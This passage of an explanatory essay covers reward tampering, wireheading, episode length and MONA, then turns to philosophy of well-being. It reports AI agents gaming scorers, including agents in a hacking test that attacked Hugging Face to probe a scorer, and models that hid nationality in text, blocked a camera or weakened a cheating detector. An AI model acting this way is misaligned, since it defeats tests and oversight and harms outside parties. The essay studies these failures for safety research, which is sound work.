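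These designs have their own drawbacks. An agent that treats the user's feedback as evidence may ignore a correction it wrongly considers uninformative, or press the user too hard for information. The designs also assume that nobody else can read the agent's reward function. If others could, the agent might change its reward function to persuade them that it would cooperate.

None of this protects the agent's sensors from tampering. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by visiting a special tile, which is like taping a small picture to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and then looking at the goal area.

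Everitt and colleagues turn to Hibbard's idea, which they call a *belief-based reward*. The reward depends on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, not on the latest image. The agent sees the real diamond before it tapes anything to its lens, and it can clear the lens later, so an accurate predictive model will keep track of the real diamond, and adding a fake one won't change the agent's belief about where the real one is.

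The agent might still tamper with the model that produces its beliefs. One model might encode 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1), and its replacement might encode it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still read the numbers in the old way would favour the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for this may resist changes to its model, including further training. The remedy is again to have the agent evaluate plans with its current model and ignore later changes. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no incentive to influence the model, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

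Even so, the reward function has to interpret the beliefs correctly, and the beliefs have to contain the relevant facts. Training a model to predict future observations does not push it to represent facts that no observation will reveal. Suppose nothing Alice could ever observe depended on whether a particular child escaped malaria. A belief-based reward could still use her general knowledge of bed nets, but not what happened to that child.

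### Can an agent maximize what it never observes?

Strictly speaking, a belief-based reward depends on the agent's history rather than on the state of the world. As Everitt and colleagues point out, a belief can't contain more information than the history it summarizes, so a reward function that takes the whole history as input can reproduce any belief-based reward. A simulator can compute reward from the true state, but a program in a real house has only data from cameras and other instruments. It therefore can't compute a reward that depends directly on whether the floor is clean, even though a designer can define one.

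One early commenter on Dewey's draft took this point further, arguing that an agent can only maximize a function of what it expects to perceive and of its own internal state. The commenter therefore objected to the word "observation" in the name of Dewey's design, because it suggested that an agent might instead maximize something unobserved.

The objection's premise is right, since an agent can only base its choices on data it holds. But it can use that data to predict an outcome it will never see, as the plant-watering robot and Kosoy's Clippy do. The objection succeeds when no possible evidence bears on the outcome, which is why Kosoy's instrumental reward functions exclude such cases.

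Another reply attacked Dewey's distinction itself. After Tyler (2011) posted the draft to an online discussion group, a reader, Curt Welch, complained that Dewey was describing reinforcement learning machines without mentioning reinforcement learning. Welch argued that any real machine must have one part that computes expected utility and another that picks actions to maximize the result. He saw no reason why the second part would not tamper with the first, just as a reward maximizer tampers with its rewards.

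Whether the machine would tamper depends on how it evaluates the plan to do so. If it predicts the number that its hardware will show afterwards, Welch is right. If it applies its current utility function to the predicted state of the world, the plan scores badly because the floor would still be dirty, however high the number. Both machines may have the same parts and data.

The practical dispute is therefore about how to calculate reward from the available data. An observation-based reward, in the narrow sense, depends only on the number on the display. A belief-based reward also depends on the agent's evidence about how that number came to be displayed. The two differ only when the agent has evidence of the deception. If somebody had installed a delusion box before the agent was switched on and left no trace of it, both rewards would be 1.0.

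### When the model is wrong or changes

Using a model also creates new ways to fail. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that his method needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent without one has simpler problems than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This is a fair point about large errors, but a small error may be more dangerous in one respect, because an agent can search for situations that its model overrates, just as a chatbot can learn which products a simulator overrates.

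A more accurate model of the world can also cause problems for an agent's goal. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic, clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent now predicts the world better, but its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

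Observation-based rewards avoid the crisis. When the agent's theory of the world changes, its sensors can still produce the same set of readings, so a reward defined on those readings doesn't change. This is probably the best argument for basing reward on perception. De Blanc recognizes the advantage but considers the approach unsatisfactory because it rewards sensor readings, which are a proxy for the state of the world.

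His own suggestion is to translate the goal from the old model into the new one. If φ(s′|s) is the degree to which state s in the new model corresponds to state s′ in the old one, the new utility is

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

A search program chooses φ and a second translation in the other direction so that each model can reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best of 10 runs produced this translation.

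| Position in the new model | Corresponding position in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right-hand end | Utility if the goal had been the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | About half 2, half 3 | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation works well for the agent's actual goal, because the right-hand end looks the same to its sensors in both models. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, with a less certain result. Perhaps the middle position should count for half, or for nothing if the old goal was to be one step from the left-hand end. The structure of the two models doesn't show which the designer meant.

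De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions. The result still suggests that a goal translates more reliably when observations determine it, so even a designer who wants a state-based reward has reason to tie it to things the agent can check.

### Does training make reward the agent's goal?

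All these arguments assume that the agent chooses whatever scores highest on its reward or utility function. Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, argued in 2022 that this is usually the wrong picture of a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. His argument mainly concerns *policy-gradient* methods, which include PPO. In their simplest form, they change the network's parameters θ after an action a in situation s by

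$$\Delta\theta \propto R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward R determines how far the parameters move. The reward therefore strengthens whatever computations in the network led to the action. The formula does not make the network represent the reward or aim for it.

Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations that led to the reward, which were probably about rubbish and bins. If the robot later works out that it could press the button itself, it may not want to. It could even reason that pressing the button would train it to care about buttons, and that less rubbish would then reach the bin. Similarly, people who know that a drug would be intensely rewarding often avoid it because they don't want to become addicts.

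Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but Turner argues that the proofs don't apply to real-world agents because they require conditions such as trying every action in every situation, which no such agent could survive. Selecting for high reward also need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for everything that accompanied the reward. If the goal in a training maze is always the only red object, training favours reaching the goal, reaching red objects and getting reward to the same extent. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet people have many other aims.

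If Turner is right, Ring and Orseau's conclusion doesn't carry over directly to trained networks. Their agent uses the box because it is defined to maximize expected reward, and a network trained on an observation-based reward might never learn to do that. But the argument is an equal problem for state-based reward, because a reward that perfectly tracked clean floors would not guarantee a robot that cared about clean floors. If every clean floor in training was also brightly lit, the robot might learn to seek bright rooms.

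The choice of reward still matters because it determines which behavior training strengthens. Suppose the robot normally receives a reward of 0.6 and finds a delusion box while exploring. Many algorithms compare each reward with the average. Under the observation-based reward, using the box scores 1.0 − 0.6 = +0.4, so training makes the robot more likely to use it again. Under the state-based reward, using the box scores 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, so training makes the robot less likely to use it again. Turner accepts that an agent which finds its reward button early in training could learn to press it, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent understands what pressing it would do.

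He has also qualified his earlier doubt that an agent would think about reward early in training, before it had learned to care about anything else. By 2025 he had recognized that a language model can already have such thoughts from its original training on text, and that RLHF might strengthen them. He now treats the question as empirical. In the experiment described earlier, reinforcement learning made a model more responsive to its beliefs about what a grader rewarded, which is some evidence that this can happen.

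An incident in July 2026 may also be relevant. OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the AI evaluation organization METR, found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Their behaviour fits Ring and Orseau's warning in one way, because they put great effort into the process that produced the score instead of the task the score was meant to measure.

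The agents' misbehaviour doesn't show that reward had become their goal. They were trying to pass a test, and a test score is not necessarily a reward that agents train on. Many of them had also mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they could not have passed honestly. An agent that has learned to complete whatever it is assigned might treat passing as part of the assignment, without caring about reward itself. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know what the agents' training had strengthened, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine earlier incidents from training. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs.

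## Should reward count effects after the episode, or after the agent is shut down?

Suppose a software company trains an AI agent to look after new customers. The agent works with each customer for a week, and the company wants customers to renew their subscriptions six months later. If the company scores the agent at the end of the week, training may favour pleasing customers over helping them. If it waits six months to assign the reward, training favours whatever increased renewals, whether that was good service or a hidden script the agent left on the company's servers to renew subscriptions without asking.

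Suppose good service alone leads to 60% renewals and the script raises the recorded rate to 90%. Writing the script earns the agent an extra 0.3 per customer if the score comes after six months, but nothing if it comes at the end of the week. Crediting the late outcome is the most direct way to train an agent to pursue it, but the agent also earns credit for every other way of raising the recorded rate during those six months.

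### How long is an episode?

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. To define "later", the section *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes two ideas that usually share that name. The *intuitive episode* is the natural unit of the task, such as a game, a conversation or the week with a customer. The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action over which training actively punishes the model for failing to optimize. Training puts no direct pressure on the model to care about anything after that period.

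Assigning a reward months later lengthens the incentivized episode, even if the intuitive episode stays the same. Training reinforces an action according to its reward, even when the reward arrives long after the agent stopped acting, so the incentivized episode lasts as long as events can still change that reward.

| How the company computes the reward | When the agent stops acting | Last moment at which events can change the reward |
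|---|---|---|
| Customer's rating after a week | Day 7 | Day 7 |
| Renewal predicted from the first week's usage | Day 7 | Day 7 |
| Actual renewal | Day 7 | Month 6 |
| Actual revenue over three years | Day 7 | Year 3 |

The second row shows that a reward can concern a late outcome without extending the episode. This reward has all the risks of a surrogate, because it gives the agent a reason to make renewal look likely by day 7. But it gives the agent no reason to interfere with anything in month 5.

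A longer episode does no harm if the agent can't affect the outcome. A model that forecasts tomorrow's temperature in Dallas gets its reward a day later, but it can't change the weather. If a model forecast a company's share price and could also trade the shares, it could increase its reward by moving the price toward its forecast.

The incentivized episode has an end, however late the reward comes. Training can't directly penalize a model for ignoring the year five trillion, because no update can depend on what happens then. But a model may still develop such long-term goals without direct pressure. If models that care about the distant future also tend to do well within the episode, selecting for good performance will favour them.

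The incentivized episode can also be longer than the period the objective covers. In 2020, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested learners in a game where giving up some reward now led to more later. The learners' objective counted only the immediate reward, but some made the sacrifice anyway, notably when an outer procedure repeatedly replaced the lowest-scoring learners with copies of the highest-scoring ones.

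For example, suppose the sacrifice loses 1 point in the current step and adds 3 points to the next. A learner that always makes it averages 2 points per step, and one that never does averages 0. The sacrifice is a loss under each step's objective, but the outer procedure compares totals over many steps, so it copies the learner that makes the sacrifice. A developer who picks the model with the best long-run results might unintentionally have the same effect.

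### Would a reward seeker care about later episodes?

The length of the episode matters most if training produces an agent that wants reward, which Turner argues is not the usual result. Such an agent could be an *on-episode reward seeker*, which wants only the reward that will reinforce its current actions, or a *beyond-episode reward seeker*, which wants reward for some larger group it identifies with, such as all copies of the same model.

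The reward's timing determines how far ahead an on-episode seeker plans. If the company assigns the reward within a week, taking control of the scoring system benefits the agent only if it succeeds within that week. If the company assigns the reward after six months, the agent could gain from joining a five-month plot. An on-episode seeker loses no reward if developers withdraw it afterwards, so it has little reason to hide its behaviour in a test that doesn't affect its reward. A beyond-episode seeker has more to lose from discovery, and its copies might work together.

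A 2026 analysis considers which kind is more likely. The main argument for on-episode seeking is that episodes may affect one another during training, which penalizes agents that give up reward in the current episode for the sake of other episodes. In one safety technique, a model does a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for honestly reporting any cheating. A beyond-episode seeker might hide its cheating so that developers don't close the loophole, and would then lose reward in the second episode. Similarly, if several copies of a model share a programming project and developers score each on its own part, a copy that neglects its part to help the others scores lower. The two motivations are also so similar that a small change to the network might turn a beyond-episode seeker into an on-episode one.

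There are also reasons to expect models to seek reward beyond the episode. Pretraining text often treats all copies of a model as one entity with one name, so a model might start out caring about reward for all of them. A model that researchers had built to cheat provides weak evidence of this. When they asked it to write instructions for a cheating detector, it tried to weaken the detector, even though nobody would apply the detector to that episode. Current training mostly keeps episodes separate, so it may do little to correct such a tendency.

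A beyond-episode seeker might also protect its goal by behaving like an on-episode seeker until training ends. It would be trying to pass the developers' tests, which would make it more likely to pass them. An agent that is still an on-episode seeker when training ends could change during use, for instance through notes that copies of it leave for one another.

For models in the near future, the main author gives these tentative probabilities, assuming that the model is one of the three types.

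| Type of reward seeker | Probability |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, protects its goal during training | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, doesn't protect its goal | 20% |

These numbers are the author's judgment, and no experiment has measured them. The author expects near-future models to be poor at protecting their goals and to have a flexible sense of who they are. If the numbers are roughly right, keeping episodes short would limit how far ahead just over half of reward seekers plan, but the rest would still have reasons to plan beyond the episode.

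### Optimizing one step at a time

One way to handle the trade-off is to separate foresight from late rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method from Google DeepMind called *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Instead of maximizing the return, MONA chooses the action $a$ in state $s$ that maximizes

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The estimate must not depend on what the action actually leads to.

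In the subscription example, an overseer who reads a clear guide for new customers can predict that it will help them stay, and reward the agent at once. If the overseer instead sees an unexplained script, they have no reason to approve it, and the agent gets no reward for it later because renewals in month 6 never count. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but training rewards only the plans whose value the overseer can see.

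Farquhar and colleagues support this with the kind of causal diagram that Everitt and colleagues used to study reward tampering. They prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state and the current step's rewards, but not later states or rewards. The agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action.

MONA was tested on tasks where an agent can gain by *multi-step reward hacking*, which takes at least two steps working together. In each comparison, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in that ordinary training let later rewards reinforce earlier steps.

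| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Correct but very simple tests, and code that passes them without solving the problem | Better code, according to separate high-quality tests |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text | Hints about nationality in the tone of the text | Decisions that don't depend on nationality |
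| Push one block into a hole while a camera watches | Block the camera's view, then push in both blocks | Push in one block |

The programming and loan tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In the loan task, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, and whether they earned more than they spent predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the difference to make its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The MONA model performed the same after the change, scoring about as well as possible without using nationality.

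The monitor mattered less than it seems. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, but the model still hid the information in its tone. They suggest that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The camera task takes place in a small simulated grid. The agent earns 1 point for each block in the hole and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when the camera detects a block going in. If pushing in one block with the camera unblocked takes 10 steps, the agent earns 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If blocking the camera and pushing in both blocks takes 30 steps, it earns 2 − 0.30 = 1.70. An agent that plans far enough ahead finds the higher-scoring route. Under MONA, the agent loses 0.01 for moving a block in front of the camera and gets no approval for it, so it doesn't learn to do it.

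These experiments show that the method can work, but the researchers designed all three tasks to make multi-step hacking possible. The language-model episodes had only two steps. In the programming task, the researchers first told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it otherwise had little room to improve. In the grid, they computed the approval from a policy that already behaved as they wanted, which a real overseer would seldom have. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed to plan several steps ahead to do the task well. Even with large errors, they could find a planning length that was long enough for the task but too short for the hack.

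### What an overseer's forecast costs

A MONA agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. In Go, rejecting such a move would only make the agent play worse, because the rules define winning exactly. But if the reward might be wrong, a strategy the overseer doesn't understand could be brilliant or could be exploiting the error, and the overseer can't tell which.

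The method also doesn't help when a single step is enough to cheat. In the programming task, the agent could write code that recognizes the expected tests and returns the stored answers. A chatbot can cheat in one reply by telling customers what they want to hear. Dividing the work into smaller steps helps only if the overseer can evaluate each step accurately.

Basing approval on what happens next can bring the problem back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues passed each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and computed the approval from that copy's decision. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. The agent no longer had to coordinate with its own later behaviour, but it could still influence a decision that affected its reward.

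Farquhar and colleagues raise the same objection to hindsight simulation, which shows the evaluator a simulated outcome before asking for feedback. They argue that forecasts are safer for very capable systems and that other methods should deal with single-step cheating. But customers' forecasts failed in the shopping experiments, so the better method depends on who makes the forecast. An independent expert who can check the product would be a much better overseer than a customer who relies on the chatbot for information.

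There is a range of options between MONA and ordinary training. The overseer might predict how useful an action will be, ask a prediction market, carry out the rest of the plan personally in a simulator, or let the agent carry it out. Each option gives the overseer more information about consequences than the one before, but also gives the agent more ways to exploit the reward. Even with a prediction market, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the trick. A designer can also let the agent optimize over the next few steps and use approval for everything after that.

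In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They considered the loss of performance too great while developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

### Paying for work once someone can judge it

Some results take years to evaluate and are hard to forecast. In AI alignment research, for example, a plan can look sound and still fail. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, discusses paying an AI system for such work later, when people can judge it. The payment would be real money or computing time that the system could spend on its own goals, subject to safety checks.

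A deferred payment isn't a reward signal, because it doesn't change the agent's parameters. It works only if the agent already values resources and cares about a time when it can use them. An on-episode reward seeker wouldn't care about money five years from now. Deferred payment therefore relies on the kind of long-term concern that MONA avoids rewarding. Thornley and MacAskill expect many advanced systems to have such concerns anyway, because resources are useful for almost any goal.

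Their proposal is for agents that are *risk-averse*, meaning that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Their example agent values wealth of $w$ dollars at

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-0.01w}$$

The value never exceeds 1, however large the fortune. Suppose the agent can rebel, with a 50% chance of gaining almost unlimited resources and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. Rebellion is then worth 0.5. If it does good alignment work instead, it gives up any chance of a successful rebellion, and it is 51% confident that people will pay it the promised sum $x$. It prefers the work if

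$$0.51\,(1 - e^{-0.01x}) > 0.5$$

which requires about $394 in present value. If the payment comes five years later and the agent discounts future money at 10% a year, the sum rises to about $633. An agent that valued every dollar equally would want 98% of the universe's resources on the same odds.

The low price depends on the agent's trust, as the same calculation shows with other levels of confidence.

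| Agent's confidence that people will pay | Present value needed | Payment needed after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $179 | $289 |
| 51% | $394 | $633 |
| 50.1% | $622 | $1,001 |
| 50% or less | No sum is enough | No sum is enough |

Bad work might also slip past the later check, which would raise the trust required. If bad work still gave the agent a 50% chance of takeover, plus a separate 5% chance of payment, the agent would have to be more than 55% confident that good work would be paid. That confidence could be hard to achieve over five years. Forethought acknowledges that developers control most of what an AI system sees, that people will make it false offers, and that society may change so much that the system doubts anyone will still pay. The paper's remedies include a long record of small payments and a legally binding trust.

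The agent's attitude to risk matters less. If the agent were 10,000 times less risk-averse, the present value needed would rise to about $3.94 million, which a company might still pay for very valuable work. But training would have to produce the right attitude at stakes that no developer can test. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to be cautious with low-stakes gambles and tested it on astronomically large ones. According to Forethought's paper, which shares an author with the study, the caution carried over substantially but imperfectly.

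*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training models to be risk-averse also made them more likely to prefer myopic rewards, so payments that arrive late may have to be larger. If an agent discounted money at 50% a year instead of 10%, the five-year payment would have to be nearly $3,000 instead of $633. If it gave no weight to anything five years away, it would not accept a payment of any size deferred that long. The paper warns against using this training as a safety measure until researchers understand such side effects.

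### A robot whose best act destroys it

An agent may not survive to observe the future outcomes it cares about. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy imagines a bodyguard robot whose main goal is to keep a certain person alive. Assassins open fire, and the robot can stop the bullets only with its own body. Blocking them may be the best action even though it destroys the robot.

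Kosoy's formalism has trouble with this case because it assumes that actions and observations continue forever. The simplest way to include death is to add an observation that the robot never receives while alive and always receives after it dies. All deaths then have the same observable consequences, so they are a single instrumental state and must get the same reward, whether or not the client survived.

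No single reward for the robot's death will work. Suppose, for example, that the robot earns 1 per step while the client is alive and 0 otherwise. It can push the client towards cover and survive, or block the bullet and be destroyed. The client's chance of survival depends on the bullet.

| Type of bullet | Robot pushes the client towards cover | Robot blocks the bullet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 100% |
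| Armour-piercing | 40% | 0% |

The robot should block an ordinary bullet but not an armour-piercing one. Pushing the client towards cover is worth an average of 0.4 per step in both cases, so the robot blocks both bullets if the reward for death is above 0.4 and neither if it is below.

A designer who trains robots in a simulator can avoid this problem by continuing the simulation after a robot is destroyed and crediting its last action if the client survives. The next version of the robot then learns from that death. But this also extends the incentivized episode past the robot's own end, so training would reward anything harmful that the robot set up beforehand to raise the client's chances. Kosoy's agent can't be trained this way, because it has only one world to learn in and no designer to fill in the reward after its death.

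Kosoy also defines a broader class of rewards that can depend on what the agent has observed so far. In principle, such a reward could distinguish the two deaths by the type of bullet the robot saw, much as an overseer might approve an action before its result is known. But the class is so broad that any behaviour is optimal under some reward in it, even behaviour with no recognizable goal. The designer would have to supply a good forecast of what happens after each kind of death.

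As a possible fix, Kosoy considers modelling the dead robot as a "ghost", which keeps observing the world but can't affect it. For example, a robot connected to a security camera might predict what the camera would show after the robot's shutdown. The robot would then predict different observations depending on whether its death left the client alive, so the two outcomes could have different rewards. Kosoy considers this fragile and unlikely to ensure reasonable behaviour, since it depends on the agent imagining observations it will never receive.

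Another repair is to allow many states of death that look the same to the agent but have different rewards. This handles the bodyguard example easily, but it brings back rewards that the agent could not discover by any experiment, so Kosoy can no longer guarantee that the agent will learn to act well.

Kosoy thinks the most promising repair is to give the agent an external adviser. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can hand decisions over to the adviser and so avoid the irreversible mistakes that the adviser knows about. It could also learn from the adviser which deaths are worthwhile, while still using experiments to estimate rewards during its life. If the adviser's actions showed that the agent should be shut down, the agent would help shut itself down. However, the agent depends on the adviser's judgment about outcomes that the agent can never check. Kosoy thinks it is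 plausible that this design can be proved to perform well, but leaves the proof to future work.

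## Can a desire be satisfied if the person never finds out?

Alice, the donor who may never learn whether her gift kept a child from catching malaria, can still get what she wanted. A desire is *satisfied* when what the person wants comes about. Feeling satisfied is a state of mind, and either can happen without the other. If the child stays healthy, Alice's desire is satisfied even if she never hears about it and so never feels satisfied. If the child has died but a forged letter convinces her that the child is well, she feels satisfied although her desire is not. *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (Choo, 2025) includes this distinction in its definition of desire satisfaction.

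By that definition, a desire can obviously be satisfied without the person finding out. Philosophers disagree about whether this does the person any good. Their word for how well a life goes for the person living it is *well-being*, and they usually sort theories of it into the three kinds that Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, set out:

- *Hedonism*: only pleasant and unpleasant experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves.
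- The *desire theory*: it is good for people to get what they want and bad for them not to.
- The *objective list theory*: some things, such as knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them.

Alice gains nothing from an outcome she never hears about if hedonism is true, but she does gain if the simplest desire theory is true. On an objective list theory, the answer depends on whether the list includes something like doing good.

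### The experience machine

The hedonist's answer has some appeal, because it is hard to see how an event could benefit Alice without affecting her life at all. The answer relies on the *experience requirement*, which Heathwood (2026) defines in *Posthumous Harm* as the claim that an event can be good or bad for a person only if their experience would have been different without it.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, is the best-known argument against the experience requirement. The machine stimulates the brain of a person floating in a tank, who feels as if they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Many people judge that a real life that felt exactly the same would be better for the person living it. If they are right, well-being can depend on facts that make no difference to a person's experience, and the requirement is false.

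The main reply is that people's reactions reflect attachment to their present lives. Someone who refuses to enter the machine may not want to leave their family or give up a familiar life. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave, compared with 13% of those told they were prisoners in a maximum security prison and about half of those told they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared about reality for its own sake, we would expect most of them to choose to leave for the life in Monaco.

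Another study found that some of the resistance is to the machine itself. Only 29% of participants would use the machine, but 53% would take a pill that had a similar effect.

These results are a good reason not to treat a refusal to plug in as proof that something besides experience matters. But they don't show that only experience matters, since about half of De Brigard's first group would have left the machine for a reality they knew nothing about. His groups were also small, averaging about 24 people.

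The case against the experience requirement can also be made without the experience machine. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and mock him in private, but who never finds out and never suffers for it. Judging this case doesn't involve imagining a switch to a different life, so attachment to the present one can't explain the common view that something bad has happened to him. A hedonist has to say that his friends may have wronged him but haven't harmed him.

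### The stranger on the train

The desire theory easily explains what is bad about the deceived man's life, since he wants loyal friends and doesn't have them. But the simplest version of the theory counts far too many satisfied desires as benefits. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to be cured, but they never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit ever knowing. If every satisfied desire is a benefit, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

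Philosophers often call Parfit's example of the sick stranger "the stranger on the train", but that name combines two of his examples. In the main text of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit meets a healthy stranger on a train and wants her to succeed in her ambitions. In Shelly Kagan's more extreme case, someone wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. If it is prime, the simplest desire theory counts that as a benefit to the person too.

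Parfit's solution, which he calls the *Success Theory*, counts only desires about one's own life. His example is a parent in exile who can never get news of his children. If the parent merely wants their lives to go well, it isn't bad for him when an avalanche kills one of them. But if he tried hard to be a good parent, and his children's lives go badly partly because of how he raised them, he has failed at something he wanted to do with his own life. Parfit says this is bad for him even though he never knows.

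Alice's case is hard to place because a single donation falls somewhere between a passing wish and a life's work. If she only has a passing wish that a child stays well, she is like Parfit with the stranger, whereas if she has spent fifty years fighting malaria, the child's health is part of whether her life's work succeeded. She could also rephrase her wish as a desire to live the life of someone whose gift saved a child, but Parfit rejects such rephrasing. When Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has really happened to Confucius. This example rules out artificial rephrasings, but it doesn't settle whether a donation is part of the donor's life.

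Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, raises a deeper objection. An author living under a repressive regime works for years on a book, and a friend smuggles it abroad and publishes it. Readers admire it, but the author never finds out. The book is part of the author's own life, yet Forrester thinks its publication does the author no good. If so, the real problem in the stranger case is that Parfit never finds out, and the Success Theory's restriction doesn't address that. This is probably the strongest objection to the restriction, but anyone who agrees that the exiled parent's life went worse will probably think the author's life went better.

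A second restriction counts only desires about one's own experiences. Parfit calls this *preference hedonism*. On this view, Freud was better off refusing painkillers near the end of his life, because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being comfortable but confused. The restriction excludes the stranger's recovery, since it isn't one of Parfit's experiences. But it also excludes the betrayal of the deceived man, because his experiences are just as he wants them to be. It therefore gives up one of the main reasons for preferring a desire theory to hedonism.

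A milder version counts desires about the outside world, but only when the person experiences their satisfaction. Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, argues that a desire theory should allow benefits that the person never experiences. Dorsey adds in a note that it is hard to justify requiring the experience unless the experience is itself valuable, and that the milder version would then differ little from preference hedonism.

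A third restriction concerns what the person believes or knows. Heathwood proposed in 2006 that people benefit from believing that they are getting what they want, whether or not they are. The obvious objection is that the experience machine can supply all the right beliefs. Heathwood accepts this consequence, but Forrester rejects it and requires that the person both get what they want and be consciously aware of it.

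To argue that awareness matters, Forrester imagines a person who has everything they want but believes they have none of it. Every day is miserable for them, but if awareness doesn't matter, their life could hardly be going better. Forrester also argues that if awareness doesn't matter, people should accept a dollar to forget that their desires are satisfied.

One alternative explanation is that people who want something usually also want to know whether they have it. Someone who never learns the truth then has one desire satisfied and another frustrated. Forrester tests this with two people who want the number of atoms to be prime. Suppose the strength of that desire is 10 and the strength of the desire to know is 1. Neither person ever finds out. If the number is prime in one person's world and not in the other's, their scores are

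$$10 - 1 = 9 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -10 - 1 = -11$$

It is hard to believe that one of them is so much better off, but this is partly because the desire is so trivial. If both had wanted faithful partners instead, many of us would accept that one was much better off than the other.

The awareness requirement can also explain the deceived man. He can't be aware of having loyal friends, because he has none, so he misses a benefit that a man with real friends enjoys. The requirement is harder to defend when a desire is satisfied but the person never hears about it. Choo gives the example of musicians who want people to love their music. It seems good for the musicians if people do, even if the musicians never find out. On Forrester's view, they gain nothing until they know. This is the strongest objection to the requirement, and it relies on the opposite of Forrester's judgment about the oppressed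 author.

The theories give the following verdicts on Alice.

| Theory | Child is well, Alice knows | Child is well, Alice has no idea | Child is ill, Alice believes the child is well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Benefits if it pleases her | No benefit | Benefits if it pleases her |
| Simplest desire theory | Benefits | Benefits | No benefit |
| Success Theory | Benefits if this is a success in her own life | Same | No benefit |
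| Belief is enough | Benefits | No benefit | Benefits |
| Awareness and satisfaction both needed | Benefits | No benefit | No benefit |

Heathwood (2019) proposes another restriction, on the kind of desire that counts. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* distinguishes merely being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that only desires of genuine attraction matter. The problem of the stranger remains, since a sympathetic traveller may be genuinely attracted to the idea of the stranger's recovery.

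### Can anything harm the dead?

If a failure he never learns of can be bad for an exile, it seems that such a failure can also be bad for someone who has died. Parfit argues that death only ensures that the person will never know, and the Success Theory already treats not knowing as irrelevant. If a father's mistakes make his children's lives go badly only after his death, he still had a worse life.

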